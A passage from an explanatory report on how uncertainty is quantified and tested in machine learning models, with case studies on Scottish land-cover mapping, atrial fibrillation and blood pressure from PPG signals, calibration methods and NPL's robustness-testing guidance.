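variance = Σ pₖ(σₖ² + μₖ²) − (Σ pₖμₖ)²

Suppose a pixel is grassland with a probability of 0.75 and forest with a probability of 0.25. A second model estimates the carbon stored in the pixel, in some unit, as 10 with a standard deviation of 1 if the pixel is grassland and as 20 with a standard deviation of 2 if it is forest. The mean is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5. The variance is 0.75 × 101 + 0.25 × 404 − 12.5² = 20.5, so the standard deviation is about 4.5. Of the variance, 1.75 comes from uncertainty in the carbon estimates and 18.75 from not knowing the class.

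Someone who kept only the most likely class would report 10 with a standard uncertainty of 1, and would miss a one-in-four chance that the true value is near 20. The mean and standard deviation also describe this result badly, because the distribution has two peaks and the mean of 12.5 lies between them. If both carbon estimates follow normal distributions, the middle 95% of the actual distribution runs from about 8.2 to 22.6, whereas 12.5 ± 1.96 × 4.5 gives an interval from about 3.6 to 21.4. A user can find the middle 95% by Monte Carlo, repeatedly drawing a class from the PMF and then a carbon value for that class.

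The uncertainty of a total over many pixels depends on whether the pixels are independent. For 100 pixels like this one, the total is 1,250, with a standard uncertainty of about 45 if the pixels are independent and about 450 if they are either all forest or all grassland. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. Bilson and colleagues treat each pixel separately, as most land cover studies do, and describe classifying many pixels jointly as an important extension.

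### Land cover in Scotland

The first of the two case studies comes from NPL's work with the University of Leicester. Anna Pustogvar, who belongs to both institutions, co-authored the framework and the paper with the technical details, *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (Bilson, McCrory and Pustogvar, 2025).

The team used images of a 20 km by 20 km area of Scotland from the European Sentinel-2 satellite mission, taken on 1 June 2020 and 1 June 2021. The inputs for each 10 m pixel were its surface reflectances in ten visible and infrared bands. A satellite measures light at the top of the atmosphere, so software has to correct for the air's effect on it, and the amount of aerosol in the air is uncertain. The team drew 25 plausible aerosol values for each image and reran the correction with each, which gave 25 versions of every pixel. They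 acknowledge that 25 is a small number and that they left out all other errors in the reflectances, though aerosol is usually the largest source of error.

Their classifier is a Bayesian form of quadratic discriminant analysis. It represents each class as a cloud of points in the ten-dimensional space of reflectances, with a normal distribution around the class's mean. Measurement error widens the cloud. If forest pixels naturally vary with a standard deviation of 3 in some band and the aerosol correction adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4, the cloud has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. With plenty of training data, the probability of class k for a new pixel x is

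P(class k | x) ∝ nₖ × fₖ(x)

where nₖ is the number of training pixels in the class and fₖ(x) is the height of its cloud at x. Wider clouds overlap more, and in the overlap the probabilities are less decisive. When there are few training pixels, the model replaces the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, which allows for doubt about the mean and the width. An engineer can read the parameters directly, because they are averages and covariances of the reflectances. But the model learns only the total width of each cloud, so it doesn't report how much of the uncertainty is due to aerosol.

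The team scored the probabilities in two ways. The cross-entropy for one pixel is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. The Brier score uses the squared differences between all the probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. For the pixel with forest at 0.75 and settlement at 0.01, the cross-entropy is 0.29 and the squared differences add up to 0.10 if the label is forest. If the label is settlement, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the squared differences add up to 1.6. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If the model had given settlement only 0.0001, the cross-entropy would have doubled to 9.2, while the Brier score would hardly have changed. The team scaled both scores so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the overall frequency of each class for every pixel.

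They trained the model on 10% of the 2020 pixels and tested it on the other 90%, in both years.

| Test year | Error rate | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.2% | 0.079 | 0.031 |
| 2021 | 5.7% | 0.567 | 0.151 |

A year later, the error rate and the Brier score were about five times higher, but the cross-entropy was seven times higher, which suggests that the model made some of the new mistakes with high confidence. The published averages of the variation ratio also suggest overconfidence. They imply that the model's predicted chance of error for an average pixel was 0.6% in 2020 and 2.3% in 2021. The increase was appropriate, but in both years the model was wrong at least twice as often as its probabilities implied.

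The pixels were also unusually easy to classify. To label a large number of them, the team used existing maps by the UK Centre for Ecology and Hydrology (UKCEH). They kept a pixel only if its class had stayed the same in the three previous years' maps and UKCEH's classifier had given that class a probability above 95%. This left 189,142 pixels, or 4.7% of the area, and none from the category "other land". The filter removes most field edges, mixed pixels and land that is changing use, where a statement of uncertainty would be most valuable. The error rate of 1.2% therefore does not show how accurate a complete map would be. It is also measured against another model's labels rather than observations on the ground. Because the team split the pixels at random, many test pixels probably had a close neighbour in the training set, which would make the 2020 figures look better still.

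The comparison with other classifiers is more informative, since they all had the same easy pixels. A random forest and a neural network did better than the Bayesian model when the training and test years were the same. When the years differed, the Bayesian model had the lowest and most consistent Brier scores. It also performed well with fewer than about 1,000 training pixels, where the random forest, a very common choice for land cover maps, was generally the weakest. The neural network had the best average cross-entropy with so few pixels, but it is also trained to minimise cross-entropy.

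It's less clear how much the explicit treatment of measurement error contributed. The team also trained an ordinary, non-Bayesian version of the classifier separately on each of the 25 versions of the data, and it gave almost identical results once there were enough training pixels. The Bayesian version's main advantage was that it still worked with very few. With 0.1% of the pixels, the team could not train the ordinary version because there were too few settlements.

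Of the five sources of uncertainty, the Bayesian model doesn't account for the choice of model. It assumes that the reflectances in each class follow a normal distribution, but those for cropland clearly don't, because on 1 June some fields are bare soil and others are green. The model also accounts for only part of the uncertainty from the training data, since it allows for errors in the reflectances but assumes that the labels are correct.

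### Atrial fibrillation from a wearable sensor

In their second case study, Bilson and colleagues take on a harder problem, classifying whether a 25-second stretch of PPG signal shows atrial fibrillation. This irregular and often fast heartbeat raises the risk of stroke, and about 59 million people had it in 2019. Doctors usually diagnose it from an electrocardiogram, but a watch or phone with a PPG sensor could monitor for it continuously.

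The data came from 134 patients in the public DeepBeat dataset and included more than 100,000 stretches of signal, over 50,000 of each kind. The team trained a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in a signal, on 110 of the patients and tested it on the other 24. Keeping each patient's data in only one of the two sets matters because a network can learn to recognise a person's pulse. The team used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty about the network's parameters.

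The network's error rate was 20.9%, its scaled cross-entropy 0.874 and its scaled Brier score 0.622. By cross-entropy, its probabilities are only slightly better than using the class frequencies for every signal. If half the test signals show atrial fibrillation, a classifier with the same error rate that gave every prediction a probability of 0.79 would have a scaled cross-entropy of about 0.74, which is better than the network's, and a scaled Brier score of about 0.66, which is slightly worse. The network's varying confidence therefore carries some information, but a number of its wrong predictions must have had very high probabilities. Its predicted chance of error averaged about 14%, and was 3.5% or less for half of the signals.

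A clinician would find these probabilities hard to rely on. Bilson and colleagues included the case to show how the framework applies to a large network, and they don't present the classifier as ready for use. They mention a study of 122 patients in which a commercial smartphone app detected every case of atrial fibrillation and wrongly flagged 1.1% of those without it.

Dropout also covers fewer of the five sources than the land cover method does. It ignores the choice of model, and it doesn't explicitly model errors in the input signals, either in training or in use. Noise in the training signals affects the probabilities only indirectly, by making the two classes harder to tell apart. Bilson and colleagues judged existing methods for including input errors in deep networks too slow for a dataset of this size.

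## Testing stated uncertainties and robustness

The atrial fibrillation (AF) network in the previous section was wrong more often than its probabilities implied. To detect this, a tester has to compare the stated uncertainties with the actual errors across many cases that have known answers and were not used in training.

Much of NPL's recent work on such tests is part of QUMPHY, the European project on PPG signals. Six measurement institutes take part: NPL, PTB (Germany), LNE (France), CMI (Czech Republic), IPQ (Portugal) and IMBiH (Bosnia and Herzegovina). The universities are Surrey, Cambridge, King's College London, Ghent, Oldenburg, Kaunas University of Technology and Technische Hochschule Mittelhessen. The other partners are two companies and a Berlin research association.

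NPL led the project's comparison of uncertainty methods, reported in QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026). It also led a follow-up, QUMPHY's *Report on validating the uncertainties obtained for existing machine learning*, which adds a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, according to QUMPHY's *Newsletter 03*. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, July 2026) gives advice for device makers and clinicians. Peter Harris of NPL wrote most of it.

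### Comparing stated uncertainties with errors

Levene's *Calibration in machine learning* explains two meanings of "calibration". A laboratory calibrates a thermometer by comparing it with a more accurate standard. In machine learning, predictions are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

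The usual measure of calibration for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class, then finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average probability of 0.95, of which 88% are correct, and another holds 400 with an average of 0.70, of which 72% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.05.

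For numerical predictions, the simplest measure is interval coverage, the share of test cases whose interval contains the true value. 95% intervals should have about 95% coverage. High coverage is easy to achieve with wide intervals. For example, an interval of 60 to 200 mmHg would contain nearly everyone's systolic blood pressure. Testers therefore also report the intervals' width.

An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a device gives 95% intervals for 1,000 signals, of which 900 are clean and 100 are noisy. The intervals contain the true value for 98% of the clean signals (882) and 68% of the noisy ones (68), which is 950 in total, or exactly 95%. The device passes the test, yet nearly a third of its intervals for noisy signals miss the true value. Harris and colleagues recommend repeating the test within groups, for example by signal quality or by class.

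### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If a trained model's uncertainties are wrong, a user can often correct them without retraining the model. This requires a calibration set, which is labelled data kept separate from the training and test data.

Histogram binning is the most direct correction. Suppose a network gives 200 signals in the calibration set a probability of AF between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 130 of them show AF. The user then replaces any later probability in that range with 0.65 (130/200). Isotonic regression works similarly, but it sets the bins from the data and ensures that the corrected probability never falls as the original one rises.

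Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T. The user divides the network's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities, and chooses the T that best fits the calibration set. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, while 0.50 stays at 0.50. Scaling never changes the predicted class. For a numerical prediction, the user multiplies the stated variance by T. If typical errors are 1.5 times the stated standard uncertainty, T is 1.5², or 2.25.

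Conformal prediction produces intervals with a guaranteed coverage. For blood pressure, with 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the steps are:

1. Run the trained model on the 99 signals, whose true blood pressures are known.
2. Give each case a score, such as the size of the error divided by the model's stated standard uncertainty.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. The rule is to multiply the target by one more than the number of cases, here 0.95 × 100, and round up if necessary.
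4. For a new signal, report the prediction plus or minus the threshold times the stated standard uncertainty.

If the threshold is 2.4 and the model predicts 130 mmHg with a standard uncertainty of 10 mmHg, the interval is 106 to 154 mmHg.

Step 3 relies on ranking the new case's unknown score together with the other 99. If the new case is the same sort of case as the rest, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which is when the interval contains the true value. The argument doesn't require normally distributed errors or even a good model, though a bad model will have wide intervals. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, so with any particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage can easily be two percentage points higher or lower.

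The assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Domain shift violates this assumption. If the 99 people were lying still and the new one is walking, the new score will probably be high, so its chance of falling below the threshold is less than 95%. The user cannot detect this from the calculation. Recalibration has the same weakness, because it assumes that future errors will resemble those in the calibration set.

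With only two classes, the conformal method often just gives the set "AF or no AF". For AF, QUMPHY instead used a variant called Venn-Abers prediction, which gives a range for the probability. It fits one isotonic regression as if the new signal showed AF and another as if it didn't.

### Results for blood pressure

QUMPHY compared eight methods on two convolutional networks, a simpler AlexNet and a larger ResNet. The networks estimated blood pressure from 10 seconds of PPG signal, using data from VitalDB, a collection of recordings from surgical patients. A sensor inside an artery supplied the true pressure.

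The researchers split the data in two ways. In one, the same 1,293 patients appeared in the training, calibration and test sets. In the other, the training set included none of the 144 test patients or 45 calibration patients. The table shows how often ResNet's intervals contained the true systolic pressure. The target was 68.3%, which corresponds to one standard uncertainty either side of the estimate. QUMPHY gives coverage as a ratio to the target, converted here to percentages.

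| Method | Coverage, familiar patients | Coverage, new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 65.5% | 64.9% |
| Single network with conformal prediction | 68.3% | 58.9% |
| Quantile regression | 65.2% | 64.9% |
| Quantile regression with conformal prediction | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 70.4% | 63.5% |

The single network predicts a mean and a variance, and quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval directly.

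All three corrections worked for familiar patients but made coverage worse for new ones. The effect was smaller at the 95% level. Conformal prediction on the single network kept systolic coverage for new patients at about 95%, but diastolic coverage (for the pressure between beats) fell from 94.5% to 92.5%.

QUMPHY suggests that the calibration and test patients may not have been similar enough, and does not rule out a fault in how the researchers implemented the corrections. It therefore draws no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients. The small number of people probably contributed, since the 16,200 calibration signals came from just 45 patients, about 360 each, and signals from one person resemble each other. The unadjusted ensemble hit the target for new patients, but this could be partly luck, since its intervals for familiar patients were too wide.

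The predictions themselves were also worse for new patients. The best average error in systolic pressure was 8.4 mmHg for familiar patients and 12.3 mmHg for new ones. Always guessing the median gives an average error of 14.9 mmHg, so for new patients the model was only about a sixth better than guessing. If its errors for new patients are normally distributed, a well-calibrated 95% interval extends about 30 mmHg either side of the estimate. For an estimate of 130 mmHg, it would run from 100 to 160 mmHg, which includes normal, elevated and hypertensive readings. Better statements of uncertainty would stop a doctor from relying on this model, but they wouldn't make it useful for diagnosing one person.

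### Results for atrial fibrillation

For AF, QUMPHY used DeepBeat, the wrist-sensor dataset from the previous section, with a new split. The test set had 15,377 stretches of signal from 24 people. Only five of these people did not have AF, so the results for "no AF" depend on very few individuals.

The table gives the results for ResNet, first for all signals and then separately for those with and without AF. The last two columns give the share of each kind that the network labelled correctly.

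| Method | ECE, all | ECE, no AF | ECE, AF | Correct, no AF | Correct, AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 | 86% | 64% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 | 88% | 61% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 88% | 61% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 95% | 46% |

Isotonic regression gave the ensemble its lowest overall expected calibration error (ECE) but its highest ECE within each class. QUMPHY concludes that the methods favour overall reliability and the larger class, which here is the signals without atrial fibrillation.

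This is partly a result of how the test works. Suppose a network gives each of 100 signals a 70% probability of "no AF", and 70 of them show no AF. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated overall. But among the signals without AF, it is always right while stating 70%, a gap of 0.30, and among those with AF, it is always wrong while stating 70%, a gap of 0.70. Grouping by the true class therefore also measures how well the network separates the classes, so a high ECE in each class doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. Grouping by something known before the diagnosis, such as signal quality or age, would be a better test of calibration.

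The drop in the share of AF signals labelled correctly, from 61% to 46%, matters more to a patient. It probably results from the usual 50% cut-off, because isotonic regression barely changed how well the network ranked signals by how likely they were to show AF. A clinic could keep the corrected probabilities and investigate anyone whose probability of AF is above, say, 30%.

As Harris and colleagues note, the dataset's AF labels reflect each patient's history, so a signal labelled AF may not contain an episode. The people without AF were also recorded separately, during exercise tests, so a network could score well by recognising exercise.

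The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. Recalibration made the ensemble much worse according to uncertainty calibration error, which compares entropy with the share of wrong predictions. But these two quantities can differ even when the probabilities are perfect. With two classes, a prediction with a probability of 0.9 should be wrong 10% of the time, while its scaled entropy is 0.47. NPL's Andrew Thompson has proposed a replacement that compares quantities of the same kind, and recalibration improved the ensemble according to that measure.

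Harris and colleagues advise users to decide first what form of uncertainty they need, such as an interval or a probability. Users should then try several methods and settings, test each one within groups as well as overall, and choose the best compromise between reliable uncertainties and accurate predictions. They recommend no single method, but generally prefer those that cover both data and model uncertainty. For an unfamiliar task, they consider a modern convolutional network on the raw signal the safest choice of network. The advice to try several settings goes beyond QUMPHY's comparison, which used one version of each method.

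### Patient groups and individuals

QUMPHY's researchers also examined whether PPG signals differ between groups of people. This is a practical concern because blood oxygen readings, which use the same kind of sensor, proved inaccurate for people with dark skin during the Covid pandemic. Using data from 823 people, they trained models to predict skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The best model was right 55% of the time and within one point 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, since a model that always predicts type III would be within one point for types II, III and IV. In a separate test, a network identified a person's sex with 71% accuracy.

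These results show that skin tone and sex affect the signal, so a blood pressure model could be less accurate for some groups. They don't show whether the model's uncertainties are less reliable for those groups. The main tables in the comparison of methods give separate results for familiar and new patients, and for AF and no AF, but not for different sexes, ages or skin tones.

A patient would most like to know whether the uncertainty is right for them. Harris and colleagues call this individual reliability and consider it the most relevant kind, but say no robust numerical measure of it exists. A single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so one outcome can't confirm a probability of 95%. QUMPHY instead plotted each blood pressure error against its stated uncertainty. The match was poor for every method and worst for new patients.

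### Robustness to noise

Venton, Harris and colleagues, all from NPL or the University of Surrey, ran NPL's most direct experiment on robustness, meaning performance on noisy or unusual inputs. Their 2021 paper, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

They used recordings from 2,678 people: 976 with AF, 918 healthy and 784 with ST depression, a change in the shape of the trace that several conditions can cause. They filtered the recordings to make a clean set, then added real noise from a public database. The noise came from slow baseline drift, electrode movement, body movement, or all three together. In the combined version, the heart signal had about 3 to 10 times the power of the noise.

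The team then turned each ECG into two kinds of image: a scalogram, which shows the frequencies present over time, and an attractor, which shows the shape of the heartbeat but not its rate. They took a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs, retrained only its last layers, and used it to classify the images. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For each class, F1 combines the share of cases the network finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

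| Training and test data | Attractor | Scalogram |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, then clean | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Combined noise, then combined noise | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The network's F1 score fell by up to 0.18 when it was trained on clean ECGs and tested on noisy ones, but by less than 0.05 when it was trained on noisy ECGs and tested on clean ones. Venton and colleagues conclude that developers should consider carefully whether to include noisy signals in the training data.

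The protection may not extend to other noise. All the added noise came from 30 minutes of recordings of each type, while the ECGs last at least six hours in total, so the same segments of noise must have appeared in both training and test data. Noise from a different electrode or kind of movement would be a harder test. The team also scored only the predicted classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network became less confident when noise caused it to misclassify an ECG.

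### Robustness to a change of setting

Noise and new groups of patients are both kinds of domain shift, so QUMPHY's blood pressure results for new patients are also robustness results, and are more recent than the ECG study. Harris and colleagues warn of a larger shift with a new dataset the project compiled, which has over six million stretches of PPG signal from more than 6,000 intensive care patients. Many of these patients were receiving heart drugs, fluids or ventilation, all of which can alter the signal. Despite the dataset's size, a model trained on it should not be used to look for AF in healthy people.

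The problem also arises with data other than heart signals. MAIBAI, another European metrology project, concerns AI used to detect disease in medical images, and hospitals may use different makes of scanner. BioAirMet concerns instruments that identify pollen and other airborne biological particles, and plants vary from place to place.

NPL's guidance on training images for autonomous ships deals with volume (whether there are enough images), variety (whether they cover the conditions the ship will meet) and veracity (whether the images and their labels are accurate). Volume can't make up for a lack of variety, since a million pictures of the North Sea in summer would contain no sea ice and few of the fishing boats found off Indonesia. The correct label can also depend on the region. For a ship entering a harbour, a red buoy marks the left side of the channel in Europe and the right side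 in the Americas, so a system trained only in Europe could recognise every American buoy and still steer to the wrong side.

### NPL's guidance on testing

Two NPL reports describe how to test for such failures. In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) distinguish robustness from three related properties. Reliability is consistent performance in normal conditions, resilience is the ability to recover from unexpected failures, and generalisability is accuracy on new data. They note that generalisability usually depends on new data having the same distribution as the training data, which may stop being true as conditions change.

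They describe three kinds of test. In differential testing, the tester runs several versions of the same algorithm on the same data and looks for disagreements. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as rotating an image. In fuzz testing, the tester feeds the system invalid, unexpected or random inputs. The first two don't need a true answer for each input. However, several versions of a network can agree on a wrong answer, as the deep ensemble's did when shown an attic.

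It's harder to know when to stop testing. For ordinary software, engineers can measure how much of the code their tests have run, but this means little for a neural network. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons the tests activate, but Levene and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that this works. They suggest that a good test set should be neither too similar to the training data nor too different from it, and should closely match the conditions of use, but they don't give numbers for either criterion.

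Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose testing for domain shift by training a model on one dataset and testing it on related datasets with different characteristics. If the model does nearly as well on those, it can adapt. If it doesn't and nobody can fix the problem, they advise switching it off in situations where it is likely to do harm. They write mainly about classification and call the extension to regression straightforward, though MATHMET's research agenda gives a less optimistic view of regression.

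The 2025 report also covers testing by third parties. An outside tester has no stake in the result, may have skills that the developer lacks, and can provide the evidence that regulators require. However, the tester could mishandle sensitive data or break the rules, and the developer may then be liable. The report recommends vetting testers, limiting their access to data and supervising them regularly.

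Both reports, like the advice on ship images, offer only guidance. Neither contains a robustness trial. In 2024, Levene and colleagues said the next step was to apply their approach to real cases.
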